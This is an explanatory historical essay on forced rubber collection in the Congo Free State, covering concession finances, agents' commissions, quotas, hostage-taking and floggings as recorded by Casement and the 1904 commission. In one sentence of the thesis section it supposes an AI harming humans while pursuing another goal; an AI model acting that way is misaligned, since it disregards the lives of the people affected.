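# Rubber extraction in the Congo Free State as mass death caused by indifference

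## What the Congo Free State was and what "indifference" means here

The Congo Free State was a territory in Central Africa that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. It covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of today's Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than seventy times that of Belgium. Legally, it was a separate country from Belgium with the same king. Leopold funded it at first with his own money and ivory, then from the 1890s with wild rubber. Officials and licensed private companies took the rubber from villagers as a tax, under threat of flogging, prison or death. The population fell steeply over the same years, by half according to some estimates.

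### A king's private state

Leopold wanted a colony and most Belgian politicians did not, so he pursued one privately. In 1876 he invited geographers and explorers to Brussels and founded an association whose announced purposes were exploration and an end to the slave trade in central Africa. He then hired Henry Morton Stanley, the explorer who had recently followed the Congo River to the sea. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley built a road past the rapids of the lower river, set up stations upstream and collected treaties, usually written in a language the chiefs could not read, in which they gave up their land.

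To turn these papers into a state, Leopold needed other governments to recognise it. He won them over around the time of the Berlin Conference, where fourteen states met from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885 to agree on trade and shipping in the Congo basin (German Federal Foreign Office, *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*). According to *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021), Britain, France and Germany accepted his claim to avoid a conflict with one another over the region.

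The conference attached conditions, which Vancouver Island University's *The Berlin Conference (1885)* reprints. All nations could trade freely in the basin, and no ruling power could grant a monopoly there or, for the first twenty years, charge import duties. The powers also promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes". Leopold had set up de facto monopolies by 1892. His government later answered that the Act placed no limit on a property owner's rights, and that the forests were state property.

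Nothing checked Leopold's power inside his own state. Adam Hochschild, who wrote the best-known popular history of the regime, noted in The New York Review of Books in October 2005 that Leopold called himself the state's "proprietor". Leopold never went there because he feared tropical disease, and he governed from Brussels, his yacht and his villas on the French Riviera.

The Congo Free State had few people to govern with. In 1900 some 3,000 Europeans lived in the territory, and the administration never had more than about 1,500 officials, or one for every 1,500 square kilometres. The historian Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, the main scholarly overview, describes a loose network of armed trading posts along the river and its tributaries. He calls the state's power "arterial" because it ran along the main channels and seldom reached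 the country between them. Until about 1890 officials mostly worked their way into existing African trade networks. They then began a war of conquest that was still unfinished in 1908.

All this cost more than ivory brought in, and the ban on import duties (relaxed in 1890) had closed off an ordinary source of colonial revenue. Rubber turned the deficits into surpluses by the turn of the century. The pneumatic tyre created a world market for it around 1890, and rubber vines grew wild across the Congo's forests. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold claimed all "vacant" land, and whatever grew on it, for the state. In practice this meant nearly everything outside villages and gardens. He leased large tracts to concession companies and had his officials exploit much of the rest.

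| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1876 | Leopold hosts the Brussels conference and founds his first African association |
| 1879–84 | Stanley builds stations and collects treaties |
| 1884–85 | The Berlin Conference sits; Leopold proclaims the Congo Free State in 1885 |
| 1891–92 | Leopold claims vacant land and its produce; Abir and Anversoise receive their concessions |
| 1892–94 | The state defeats the Zanzibari slave and ivory traders of the east |
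| 1893 | The system of armed posts and rubber quotas begins in the Equator district |
| 1903 | The British consul Roger Casement travels up the river to investigate |
| 1904 | Britain publishes his report; campaigners found the Congo Reform Association |
| 1905 | The state's own commission of inquiry publishes its findings |
| 1906 | Abir and Anversoise withdraw, their rubber nearly exhausted |
| 1908 | Belgium annexes the territory, which becomes the Belgian Congo |

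### Who did what

The king set the direction and personally pressed his subordinates for more rubber. In Brussels, the departments of foreign affairs, finance and the interior turned his wishes into laws and circulars. A department head who disagreed could resign. A governor-general sat at Boma, near the mouth of the river, with district commissioners and the heads of smaller posts below him. These officials were all Europeans, and many were young men with no training for the work. The state had trouble recruiting because the pay was modest and many recruits died, so it borrowed officers from the Belgian and Italian armies and kept men it had reason to dismiss.

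The concession companies were private firms with powers normally held by governments. The two largest, Abir (the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company) and Anversoise, could tax the people in their territories and use force on them. The state kept a large financial stake in the business. Each company post had one or two European agents. An agent counted the men in the surrounding villages, set each man a fortnightly rubber quota, and earned more when more rubber came in.

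An agent could not watch men scattered through a forest, so he relied on sentries, armed African guards who lived in the villages. The companies generally recruited them from other parts of the Congo because, according to Lowes and Montero, they thought strangers would be more willing to use violence. One sentry in each village served as its head, the *kapita*. Historians know little about who these men were. Some came from groups that had long dominated their neighbours, and some were former slaves. Roes suggests that others may have been local people who had to choose between becoming sentries and being hunted by them.

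The Force Publique, the state's army, backed up the sentries. It had white officers and African soldiers, many of them conscripts or captives whom the state had "liberated" from slave traders. Where the state ran the rubber business itself, soldiers enforced the quotas. Elsewhere they came when a company's own men could not put down resistance.

A powerful chief might ally himself with the state and push its demands onto weaker neighbours. A chief who refused to cooperate could be removed, detained or killed, and the *kapita* then took over much of his authority. Ordinary villagers gathered the rubber, supplied the posts with food, carried loads and cut wood for the steamers. Men resisted by fleeing across borders, cutting down the vines, killing company agents and rebelling. Soldiers also mutinied.

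Most of the people who did the shooting were Africans, several steps removed from the men in Brussels who wanted the rubber, so no single person had to decide on both the revenue and the deaths.

### The thesis, and three ways to kill

This section examines the claim that the regime killed on a vast scale because it disregarded people's lives in pursuing its goals, not because it wanted them dead. Hochschild holds a similar view. In his 2005 essay he wrote that a forced labour system may be as deadly as genocide but is different, and in a reply to a critic in The New York Review of Books in January 2006 he used the phrase "reckless destruction of life". *The Crime of the Congo*, a chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide*, records that historians still argue over the word genocide. The claim also interests people who worry about artificial intelligence, because they fear a machine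 that harms humans in this way while pursuing something else.

The state's hospital for Africans at Léopoldville, the river port above the rapids, illustrates this indifference well. Casement visited it in June 1903. In *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, Casement (1904) described three decaying mud huts, two of them almost roofless, in which seventeen people were dying of sleeping sickness. Most lay on the bare ground. One woman had fallen into the fire and burned herself badly. In the workshop for the state's steamers, a couple of hundred yards away, he found "brightness, care, order, and activity".

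The huts were the only hospital for the state's large African workforce in the district, which Casement thought was on the whole well cared for. The state housed these workers in orderly lines while they could work, but left them in the dirt once they could not. There is no sign that anyone wished the patients dead. The doctors deplored the huts, and a missionary who complained was told that a proper building had to wait for plans under consideration elsewhere. Sleeping sickness was incurable in 1903, so a better hospital would have eased these deaths but not prevented them. Neglect of the sick is easy to attribute to indifference, but most of what made the Congo notorious was deliberate violence.

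Three invented cases help to keep the motives apart.

Hatred here means wanting the victims dead for its own sake. For example, a landowner poisons the well in the next valley because he hates the people there, even though he gains nothing by it and would have paid to do it.

Indifference here means giving the victims' lives little or no weight while pursuing something else. For example, a mill owner diverts a stream to turn his wheel, knowing that people live in a village downstream but never asking what they drink, and the villagers die of thirst.

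Instrumental violence is deliberate harm used as a means to something else. For example, a quarry owner who needs labour whips one villager in public to make the others come to work. He intends the pain, but he inflicts it to get stone quarried.

If the villagers in each case moved away overnight, the poisoner would be delighted and the mill owner would not notice, but the quarry owner would be ruined.

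Rubber collection was much more like quarrying than milling, because it took labour but almost no capital or training. "Indifferent" can describe the goal of this system, but not the violence that served it. Flogging a man whose basket was too light is a deliberate act, and so is shooting him to frighten his neighbours. But if the people directing the system wanted rubber and revenue, and counted a death neither as a gain nor as much of a loss, then the system was indifferent in its aim even though its agents used terror intentionally. A quarry owner can be indifferent in the same way if he whips a man on purpose and, when the man dies of it, minds only that he is a worker short.

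A letter that Roes quotes shows how hard it can be to separate indifference from hatred in one person. Jules Jacques, commissioner of the Lake Leopold II district, learned that people from Inongo had been cutting down rubber vines. He told a subordinate to beat them into "absolute submission or complete extinction", and to warn them that he would exterminate them all if they cut one more vine. The threat was instrumental, since it was conditional on their cutting more vines. But he also called them filthy scum, which he did not need to do to protect the vines. Roes finds contempt and "intense hatred" of Africans in many Europeans' writings from the Congo, and some of the cruelty went well beyond what a larger rubber harvest could explain. The thesis is compatible with a good deal of hatred among the men on the spot. It would be seriously weakened if hatred drove the killing, so that the deaths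 would have continued without any rubber to collect.

Indifference also does not require that lives counted for nothing at all. The state had laws against ill-treatment and courts to apply them. In its note of September 1903 to the powers that had signed the Berlin Act, the Congo government said that it had never denied that crimes took place, that its courts punished the offenders, and that the labour tax came to no more than forty hours a month. On this account, the deaths by violence were ordinary crimes in a large and difficult country. Lowes and Montero conclude that the government objected to the violence in principle but allowed and encouraged it in practice. Roes points to the light penalties that courts gave for crimes against Africans. Rare enforcement and light penalties are some evidence of how little weight the lawmakers gave to the people the laws covered, though in the Congo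 they are also evidence of a shortage of judges.

Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain, thought the explanation lay in how the Congo Free State was governed. After visiting two of its posts on the Nile in January 1903, he wrote, in a letter printed with Casement's report, that it was run "almost exclusively on commercial principles", and rather short-sighted ones. His visit was hurried, as he admitted, and he served a neighbouring empire. But short-sightedness matters to the thesis because a business that depends on labour has a selfish reason to keep its labourers alive, even if it cares nothing for them. Indifference alone therefore does not explain why so many died. The collectors must also have seemed easy to replace, or the people who profited from them must have been unable or unwilling to look beyond the next delivery.

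## How the demand for revenue was set and passed down to agents

Leopold's state was short of money from the start, and much of what its agents did to villagers began as a way to make up the shortfall. Roes attributes the shortage to a weak capital base, since the king was almost the only investor, and to his wish to fund costly imperial projects from local taxes. There was little business to tax, and the Berlin Act ruled out import duties until 1890. Belgian investors preferred other countries. In *Returns on Investments during the Colonial Era*, a study of colonial share prices, Buelens and Marysse (2006) note that Russia was their favourite destination before the First World War. Until 1902 few Belgian firms took much interest in the Congo, apart from some trading companies, most of them from Antwerp.

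Meanwhile Leopold was paying for expeditions towards the Nile and a war against the Zanzibari traders in the east. The state saved money by taking food and labour from local people. Its columns marched without enough supplies and raided villages for food. The army took in "liberated" slaves partly because they were cheap. Posts demanded food and porters from the people around them, and the local official decided how much and when. Roes points out that underfunding also weakened the posts' ties to the central administration, so the state became harder to control as it demanded more.

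None of this improved the budget much. Plasman, in *Le Gouvernement bicéphale de l'état indépendant du Congo et le red rubber*, a study of how the governments in Brussels and the Congo dealt with violence, dates the deficit years to 1892–97. He also describes Leopold's long fascination with Java, where the Dutch had made farmers grow crops that sold well on world markets. The Congo's rubber needed no planting because it already grew in the forest, and the pneumatic tyre had made it worth collecting.

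### Land and labour

The state needed to own the forest to draw revenue from it. Decrees in 1891 and 1892 claimed "vacant" land and its produce and split the country into three zones, which Lowes and Montero describe. The private domain belonged to the state, which leased parts of it to companies and set aside another part, the Crown Domain, for the king. A second zone stayed closed until the state decided what to do with it, and most of it later went to a company in Katanga, in the south-east. Anyone could trade in the third zone at first, but the Kasai region in the south lost that freedom in 1902.

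Within the private domain, the state owned the rubber even before it was tapped, so villagers had none of their own to sell and European merchants could no longer buy it from them.

Ownership alone brought in no revenue, because someone still had to spend days in the forest collecting the rubber. The state therefore declared this work a tax, reasoning that colonised people should pay for their own administration and, as they had no money, could pay in labour. Roes writes that the two principles together turned much of the country, in law, into one enormous plantation. Brussels demanded the revenue and supplied the legal theory, but Roes thinks historians should ask how much of that theory came from officials in the Congo who were already extracting goods by force.

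Under the rubber tax, the state made money from every additional kilogram, so it had no natural point at which to stop demanding more. A government that levies a head tax, by contrast, gains nothing from a man's extra work once he has paid.

### The concession contracts

Roes sees the leases to companies as another way to save money, one that other poor colonial administrations in the region also used.

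Abir's 1892 contract gave it the sole right for thirty years to the rubber, copal (a resin) and other forest products of the Lopori and Maringa river basins. Anversoise received the same right in the Mongala basin for fifty years. The contracts used river basins as boundaries because Europeans had not yet mapped most of the interior. The state promised Abir "all facilities" and the help of the district commissioner, but left the risk to the company. In practice, the state also supplied guns, ammunition and soldiers to set up the posts.

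Much of Abir's first capital came from John Thomas North, an English speculator who had made his fortune in Chilean nitrates. British investors held 1,880 of the 2,000 ordinary shares. The state took half of the company's 2,000 profit shares, which entitled their holders to whatever remained after a 6 per cent dividend. In 1898 Abir moved its registration to the Congo to pay less tax and escape Belgian company law. British investors withdrew, and the state then held 1,000 of the 2,000 shares in the new company.

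Lowes and Montero write that the state collected 2 per cent of the companies' profits in return for the land, and that Leopold himself was the majority stakeholder in both. They cite the historian Robert Harms for this, but going by his figures in *The end of red rubber* (1975), a study of Abir's collapse, the 2 per cent tax was a small part of the state's income from that company in 1900. Harms added together the state's share of the dividends, the tax on profits, and an export duty of half a franc per kilogram, and reached a total of about 2.57 million francs. Dividends on the state's 1,000 shares, at 2,100 francs each, made up 2.1 million of that. The tax would have brought in somewhat over 80,000 francs if profits were about as large as the dividends.

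The claim of a majority is also inaccurate for Abir, where the state held 1,000 of the 2,000 shares, exactly half. The distinction between king and state meant little under an absolute ruler, though it determined which account the money went into. Roes says only that the state kept a large financial interest in Anversoise.

The state was a poor supervisor of the companies because it shared in their profits. If Abir had collected less rubber, the state would have lost about as much as all the private shareholders together.

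### What the rubber earned

Abir spent 1.35 francs per kilogram of rubber in 1897, of which 0.45 francs went on storage, 0.40 on transport, 0.25 on export duty and 0.25 on paying the villagers, usually in goods. A kilogram sold in Europe for 6.30 to 6.50 francs in 1894, and for 8 to 10 francs in 1898. By 1899 the company had written off its entire original investment.

| Year | Dried rubber (tonnes) | Profit (francs) | Dividend per share (francs) |
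|---|---|---|---|
| 1892–94 | no figure | 131,340 in total | about 2 |
| 1895 | 70 | no figure | no figure |
| 1898 | 410 | 2,482,697 | 1,100 |
| 1900 | no figure | highest in its history | 2,100 |
| 1903 | 951 | second highest | no figure |

The profit for 1898 works out at about six francs per kilogram, twenty-four times what the collector received. The boom lasted until 1903. By 1904 output had fallen by more than half as the vines ran out (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Web Appendix for Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*).

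Harms could find only budget estimates for the state as a whole. Estimated revenue for 1900 was about 26 million francs, of which Abir contributed roughly a tenth. But the 26 million included a 2 million franc advance from the Belgian treasury, a million from the king and 700,000 from the Crown Domain, so the budget still depended on outside help despite the income from rubber. Harms cites the historian Jean Stengers, who showed that actual revenue generally exceeded the estimates, so Abir's share was probably a little smaller than a tenth.

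The money is harder to trace after that, partly because Leopold had the evidence destroyed. According to Plasman's *Léopold II potentat africain*, the state sold its accounting records in 1906 to make room in the archives. In 1908 it burned most of its remaining papers because the king did not want the Belgian government to learn about his finances. Plasman partly reconstructed those finances from private papers and found that the Crown Domain, which Leopold formally created in 1901, served partly as a pension fund for the royal family and partly as a fund for public works.

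Sir Harry Johnston, a contemporary British explorer and colonial administrator, estimated that Leopold had taken at least 20 million dollars out of the country, even after allowing him a generous profit, a salary and the money he had advanced. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State*, which reports this estimate, also says that many officials on the state's own lands were honest men who treated Africans considerately. Roes doubts that personal enrichment was Leopold's main aim. In his view, Leopold's colonialism was essentially a political project, and much of the money went to military expeditions in Africa and grand architecture in Belgium.

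Whether the king wanted palaces or an empire on the Nile matters little to the question of motive. Both required money, and the deaths of villagers did not help him get it.

### Pressure from Brussels

Two notes to the king show how quickly priorities in Brussels changed. In July 1891 Edmond van Eetvelde, the secretary of state who ran much of the Congo's government from Belgium, wrote to the king about Charles Lemaire, the first commissioner of the Equator district. He thought Lemaire a good agent but too eager to collect taxes in kind, which risked turning the local people against the state. In November 1892, Plasman reports, van Eetvelde and a colleague advised the king to press Lemaire to practise "practical politics" by seeking recruits, rubber and other products.

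Lemaire received a warning and, sixteen months later, encouragement for much the same behaviour. The system of armed posts and quotas began in his district the following year. The notes show that senior officials in Brussels understood the danger and then decided to put rubber first. They do not prove that the king's pressure caused the system, since Lemaire was already inclined towards such methods.

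Théophile Wahis, who became governor in 1891, was caught between Brussels and the officials in the Congo. One of his first acts was to forbid his officials to burn villages as a reprisal. He soon discovered that they acted largely independently despite the strict formal hierarchy, and that the long-serving ones ignored the law. Brussels would not compromise either. Near the rapids of the lower Congo, the state forced men to carry loads for the rubber and ivory trade, the Nile expedition and the eastern war at the same time, until they rebelled. Wahis admitted that some officials had been brutal and blamed van Eetvelde for the orders. He then sent in the army, because the political demands left no room for reform.

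Legal reform also failed. Marcellin De Saegher, a magistrate whom van Eetvelde had once asked for regular reports on the courts, returned in 1893 with proposals to improve them. According to Plasman, the proposals failed because the government had by then stopped trying to build a state under law and was acting for reasons of state instead.

Leopold sometimes told his agents to behave better. In June 1897, after attacks in the British and German press, he sent officials at every level a solemn letter asking them to be firm but brotherly towards Africans. The state also sent out inspectors and recruited more professional magistrates. Plasman finds that these measures had some long-term effect on the courts but did not fundamentally change the system. The companies obtained the right to police their own concessions. They could treat a village that failed to deliver its rubber as in rebellion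 and send armed men to restore public order.

The companies also hired senior administrators away from the state, which in turn passed them officers it could no longer employ itself. Hubert Lothaire, who had caused a diplomatic crisis in 1895 by hanging an Irish trader after an irregular trial, became Anversoise's director in Africa. People at Anversoise recommended bribing the district commissioner to secure his full cooperation. Émile Lemery, who ran the Lomami company, another concession, told friends that his thirteen or fourteen tonnes were "rubber stinking of blood" and that the work required gunfire.

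### The agent's pay

An Abir agent earned 1,800 francs a year, sometimes rising to 2,100 in his second year, plus 60 francs a month in trade goods to buy food. He also received a 2 per cent commission on his rubber. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga, one of the larger posts, made 16,800 francs in commission, at least eight times his salary. Plenty of men applied for the jobs. The company hired agents on the understanding that they would raise a post's output by between half a tonne and three tonnes a month, and if production fell short, it took the lost profit out of their pay.

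An agent could increase output by adding villages to his post or by demanding more from those he already had. The commander of the concession's police, who might have restrained him, was a state employee, but Abir paid him bonuses for effectively putting down revolts and punishing villages that fell behind.

The commission also helps to explain why a business that depended on labour did so little to protect its labourers, since an agent earned little from any one of them. Abir's books listed 47,000 collectors in 1906. If there were about as many in 1903, each brought in about 20 kilograms on average that year. At ten francs a kilogram, this was worth 200 francs, of which the company kept perhaps 170 after costs. The agent's commission on those 20 kilograms was four francs, assuming that Abir calculated it on the European price. Even a man who delivered the usual quota of 4 kilograms every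 fortnight would have earned his agent only about 20 francs a year.

So when a collector died, the company lost a modest sum and the agent lost hardly anything. If the death frightened fifty other men into bringing in a tenth more, the agent gained about 20 francs a year, which could make it worthwhile to him even if he hated no one. These figures are rough and exclude losses from men fleeing or rebelling because of the violence, which could cost an agent far more. But those losses often came later, when he might have left.

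### Why nobody waited

Agents signed up for three years and typically spent about two at any one post, so they had little reason to conserve the forest. From 1896 the state required Abir to plant 150 rubber trees or vines for every tonne it exported, and in 1902 it raised the number to 500. One of the prescribed vines yielded no rubber for its first eight years, by which time the post would typically have changed hands several times. An agent who planted it properly lost commission while doing work that would benefit a later agent. State forestry officers found some plantations smaller than the rules required and others that existed only on paper.

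The owners had a reason to extract rubber quickly, even though a lease of thirty or fifty years should have encouraged a company to look after its vines. Planters were starting to grow rubber trees in Southeast Asia, and the price was likely to fall once those trees matured. Leaving rubber in the forest made sense only if it would later sell for enough to make up for the wait, so anyone who expected a glut had good reason to sell early.

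Rubber prices kept rising for some years before falling after 1910, when plantation rubber reached the market in quantity. Harms notes that rubber sold for 13.5 francs a kilogram in Antwerp around the time the state took back Abir's concession in 1906, about twice the 1894 price. Leopold also had a political reason to take the money while he could, since Belgium had considered annexing the Congo as early as 1894–95.

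It is uncertain how far such calculations guided the king. The planting orders suggest that his government wanted the rubber to last, or at least thought it should appear to. The evidence for haste is much stronger lower in the chain of command. Harms argues that the Abir system was designed to keep increasing production, and the agents who ran it had no stake in what the forest would yield five years later.

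In November 1903 the state issued a decree limiting forced labour to forty hours a month. Two months earlier, it had told the foreign powers that this was already the burden. Its administration in Brussels also made clear that revenue should keep rising.

Officials could obey both instructions only if each man gathered rubber faster or more men gathered it. Gathering it faster became harder every year as the vines near the villages disappeared. Lowes and Montero report that men in the Baringa area, inside Abir's concession, spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest. Even at six hours a day, that is about 130 hours a month, more than three times the limit. An Abir agent lost money when the rubber fell short, but his pay did not depend on how long the men had worked.

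## How a rubber quota was enforced in a village

Abir's agents earned commission on rubber that other men gathered where the agents could not see them, in swamp forest that could be two days' walk from the nearest village. Casement saw how the agents enforced collection when he stayed at Bongandanga, the company's post on the Lopori river, from 29 August to 3 September 1903. He also questioned people outside the concession, on state land and in villages that supplied a smaller firm, the La Lulanga company, where the methods were much the same.

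### The list of men

Abir listed the men of each village in a book. Depending on his age and strength, a man owed rubber or, if he lived close to the post, food such as antelope meat, cassava bread and fowls. One agent showed Casement lists of 242 names for a district about 20 miles away. The agent said that the government fixed what each man owed and the company only collected it.

Some agents called the rubber a tax and others called it trade. Casement objected that a tax should not become a company's profit, and that trade should not need armed guards and a prison. The confusion helped the company, which could demand rubber as a tax that villagers could not refuse and still keep the proceeds as trade.

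The list of collectors was useful only if the men on it stayed in their villages. Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry* condenses the findings of the three jurists whom Leopold sent to investigate in 1904, and adds notes from missionaries. One missionary, Mrs Ruskin, reported that nobody at Bongandanga could visit another village without a permit. Sentries who caught a man without one might let him go for a bribe, wound him, or take him to the agent's prison. By law, Africans had the same freedom of movement as Europeans, but local officials reasoned that all unoccupied land belonged to the state, so nobody could settle on it without permission. The decrees that had given the state its rubber therefore also helped to keep the collectors in place, and soldiers pursued those who fled.

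The lists were slow to change when people died or left, so a death did not reduce what the agent expected to receive, at least until someone made a new count. In the state's villages near Coquilhatville, the capital of the Equator district, Casement found that some counts were many years old and that the population had since fallen greatly. The commissioners noted that officials treated the tax as a debt of the whole village. According to Macalpine, a village with seven or eight men might have two or three in prison for a shortage, which left the others to make up the full amount.

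### Ten days in fourteen

At Bongandanga the agent put the fortnightly quota at 3 kilograms of dried rubber a man instead of the usual 4. At that rate, 242 men would supply about 730 kilograms. Rubber loses weight as it dries, so each man had to bring in considerably more than 3 kilograms. The district had been supplying 7 tonnes a month, and the company hoped to raise this to 10.

To get rubber, a man cut into the bark of a vine, let the sap run into a container and emptied it every few hours. The commissioners did not think the work hard in itself, but men had stripped the vines near the villages and often had to walk for two days or more to find others. They slept in makeshift shelters without their usual food, exposed to rain and wild animals. Then they carried the rubber to the post and had two or three days at home before they set out again.

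Lowes and Montero's figure for Baringa, ten days in every fourteen, comes to 260 days a year and, at the usual quota, 104 kilograms of rubber. The men Casement met at Bongandanga were away for five or six days. The table converts both figures into monthly hours, assuming an eight-hour day, and compares them with the legal limit.

| | Days per fortnight | Days per year | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
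| Baringa | 10 | 260 | 173 |
| Bongandanga | 5 to 6 | 130 to 156 | 87 to 104 |
| Legal limit | 2.3 | 60 | 40 |

Men at Baringa therefore worked more than four times the legal maximum, and men at Bongandanga more than twice. The Bongandanga figure leaves out the march to the post and the day of delivery. Both figures assume an eight-hour day, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A man who spent 260 days a year in the forest would have kept within the law only if he worked less than two hours on each.

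By the same figures, a kilogram of dried rubber took about 20 hours to produce at Baringa. A lawful quota of forty hours' work a month would therefore have been roughly two kilograms, or a little under one kilogram a fortnight, less than a quarter of what Abir demanded.

The commissioners counted walking and sitting in camp as work. They found that travel took up most of a collector's time, and they called the arrangement a flagrant violation of the forty-hour law. They proposed that men go to the forest only once every three months, stay longer and take their wives. This would have saved a great deal of walking without reducing the amount of rubber collected. But an agent would have had to wait three months to find out who had fallen short, and he would not have gained the time saved.

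### Market day

Every fortnight the sentries marched the collectors to Bongandanga in a long file. An agent sat on his veranda and weighed each man's rubber. Those who had brought enough took it to a shed, where eighty to a hundred men sat cutting it into pieces while sentries with rifles watched from the corners. The men then spread the pieces on shelves to dry.

The company paid the villagers in knives, machetes, beads and a little salt. Casement bought one young man's pay for the fortnight, a string of 39 glass beads, for five teaspoonfuls of salt. The young man admitted that his basket had been less full than his companions'.

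A man whose rubber weighed too little went to the post's prison. Casement watched sentries drag one away and hit him in the mouth when he struggled. Later he counted fifteen men and youths weaving mats under guard, some of them defaulters from the previous market. Defaulters usually stayed until the next market. Slow collectors also had to fell and haul timber. Casement saw 33 trunks they had brought in, each weighing at least half a ton.

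The agent said that the authorities had rejected a plan to send stubborn men to distant posts from which they could not run home. But about thirty people in one town gave Casement the names of men whom the company had already sent to a post 340 miles away by water. Three had died there and only two had come back.

Agents also used the chicotte, a whip of hippopotamus hide, though the heads of posts had no legal right to flog anyone. The agent at Bongandanga said his prisoners were fed and not badly treated. Others told Casement that twice that year men had been flogged so badly that their friends had to carry them from the post. The commissioners, who visited several Abir posts, concluded that agents habitually flogged collectors and imprisoned women. According to Macalpine's summary, hardly anyone there denied it.

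An agent did not need to be especially cruel for all this to happen. Bongandanga was apparently one of the milder posts. Its agents told Casement that the other posts were much stricter, and he thought the man in charge was trying to limit the harm as far as his duties allowed.

### The sentries

According to Lowes and Montero, each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with muzzle-loading cap guns in the surrounding villages. The legal limit was 25 rifles per post, which the larger garrisons far exceeded. Casement estimated that Abir had at least twenty posts and some 550 rifles, including those on its two steamers, and perhaps six times as many cap guns. In 1903 one post received 17,600 rifle cartridges, or 220 per rifle even if it had 80 rifles.

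If twenty posts had shared the 47,000 collectors on Abir's books in 1906, there would have been one village sentry for every 25 to 35 men, enough to control a village but far too few to follow the men into the forest.

Guards from outside the village were as ready to use force as the companies had expected. The commissioners thought them the worst kind because they showed the villagers no restraint. They had no relatives in the village to hold them back, and they owed their guns and positions to the company. The commissioners used the word *capitas* for a second type of guard, whom the agent picked from the village itself. But Lowes and Montero describe the *kapita* as usually an outsider, so practice may have differed between posts.

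The rubber tax helped to supply the soldiers who enforced it. One state soldier, guarding a village near Coquilhatville, told Casement that he had signed on for a third term because the tax had made life impossible in his own village, hundreds of miles away. He said with a laugh that he preferred "to be with the hunters rather than with the hunted".

Once in a village, a *kapita* gathered eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated the men in authority. He made the heads of families carry earth and rubbish alongside slaves, and took their wives and daughters for himself. Most able-bodied men were away in the forest, so few were left to oppose him. In one village, Casement tried to question the chief, but a sentry interrupted and answered for him. When Casement asked whether the people caught fish in the river, the sentry said they had no time because they had to get rubber.

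Sentries also used their power to enrich themselves. Two men from a village under the La Lulanga company said that they had delivered their rubber without first showing it to the local sentry and paying him a commission. When they came home, they said, they found that he had shot two people dead and had tied a man and a boy to trees and shot them in the arms. He demanded 2,000 brass rods, the local currency, to let the man and boy go. The two men said that the company's director did nothing about it. The sentry's violence earned him money but brought the company no rubber, and he could extort villagers this way because his employers gave him a gun and did not ask how he used it.

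Several chiefs from the Baringa district brought the commissioners bundles of sticks, one stick for each person sentries had killed. One chief put the number at 120 in his village in recent years. The commissioners did not vouch for that count, but they had supporting evidence in a document from Abir's director, which showed that villagers had killed or wounded 142 of the company's sentries in the first seven months of 1905. Macalpine records that the director defended the use of sentries as a necessary evil.

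### Wives as hostages

Casement arrived unexpectedly in a village on a tributary of the Lulongo and found two La Lulanga sentries guarding fifteen women in an open shed. Five were nursing babies and three were about to give birth. The senior sentry took him for a missionary and talked freely. He said he was holding four of the women until two towns settled a dispute, and the other eleven until their husbands brought in enough rubber. When Casement asked why he had not caught the men, since collecting rubber was their work, the sentry replied, "If I caught and kept the men, who would work the rubber?"

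The women could go home with their husbands only if the men brought the full amount on the next market day. The sentry made the village chief feed the women, and at night the sentry and his companion tied them together by the neck or the ankle. The sentry said his employers had told him to do this and that it saved a great deal of trouble. The company later gave a different explanation, which Casement rejected because it contradicted what he had seen.

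Abir's posts had a *maison des otages*, or house of hostages, which also served as the prison for defaulting collectors. At Bongandanga the agent apologised to Casement for having no meat. The hunters had blamed heavy rain, and the agent said he would have to send out and catch some women that night. Sentries led a group of women past the mission church that evening. Three days later Casement met fifteen more on their way to the prison because their husbands were late with meat. He saw several elderly headmen cross the river to hunt for the animals they needed to free their wives. One husband brought his baby daughter to the mission. She was dangerously ill because her mother was in prison and he could not feed her. The agent released the mother when the missionary asked him.

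Two sentries could hold fifteen women hostage in a shed, which gave their husbands a strong reason to come back with full baskets. Watching the men during ten days of collecting in a swamp would have taken nearly one guard for each man. By holding the women, the agent did not need to know where the men had gone or how they worked, and he kept the men's labour, which he lost when he locked them up instead.

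All this depended on how much the men cared about their wives. An agent who didn't care whether a woman lived could still understand how much her life mattered to her husband.

Many jailers did not feed their hostages, even though a dead hostage was useless to them. Somerville Gilchrist, a missionary whom Macalpine quotes, looked into the hostage house at the Abir post of Mompono and saw a crowd of starving women and children. One woman, who had given birth two days before, told him she had had nothing to eat. In Anversoise's territory, an employee from Lagos who was convicted of illegally detaining women told Casement that more than a hundred women and children had starved to death in his custody. He blamed his superiors, who had ordered the arrests and sent no food.

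In 1901 the appeal court at Boma reduced this man's sentence. One of its reasons was that the heads of the company had led their agents, by example and tolerance, to disregard the lives of Africans. Another was that some officials had knowingly allowed the detention of women. The state had banned such detention long before the commissioners arrived, but had not managed to stop it.

These deaths are among the clearest cases of indifference in the record. The arrests were deliberate and had a purpose, but starving the prisoners defeated that purpose. They starved because nobody in charge thought it important enough to feed them.

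### The chiefs

An agent could also hold a chief responsible for everyone in his village. According to records cited by Lowes and Montero, 44 chiefs from the villages around one Abir post were in prison in July 1902. The commissioners found that agents could keep chiefs for months and make them do menial work, and that the chiefs were often not at fault. Mrs Ruskin had seen respected chiefs tied neck to neck, working on roads and cutting grass while armed boys watched them.

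Near Bongandanga, the company arrested one chief because another man in his town had failed to bring antelope meat. When it released him after six weeks, he was too weak to walk the two miles home. He collapsed on the way and died early the next morning, in June 1903. Sentries had earlier come for the chief of the same town, and his people had gathered to protect him. A man who was there told Casement that a sentry had shot him in the thigh and killed his friend. After an inquiry, the sentry had to leave the district, but he was soon free again. The wounded man still had to hunt, and had just spent six weeks in prison for not bringing meat.

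State officials treated chiefs much the same way. Near Coquilhatville, a chief who had been imprisoned after falling short on food deliveries escaped, and the district commissioner made his younger brother chief instead. The brother begged repeatedly to be relieved of the post. His part of the village had eight men, who had to supply bread, fish, roofing mats and firewood every week and help hunt game for the Europeans. To pay his share of a fine, he pawned his small nephew for 1,000 brass rods, or 50 francs. When Casement saw him again a month later, only five men were left, and two boys were in prison because the village's deliveries had fallen short by less than a franc each time.

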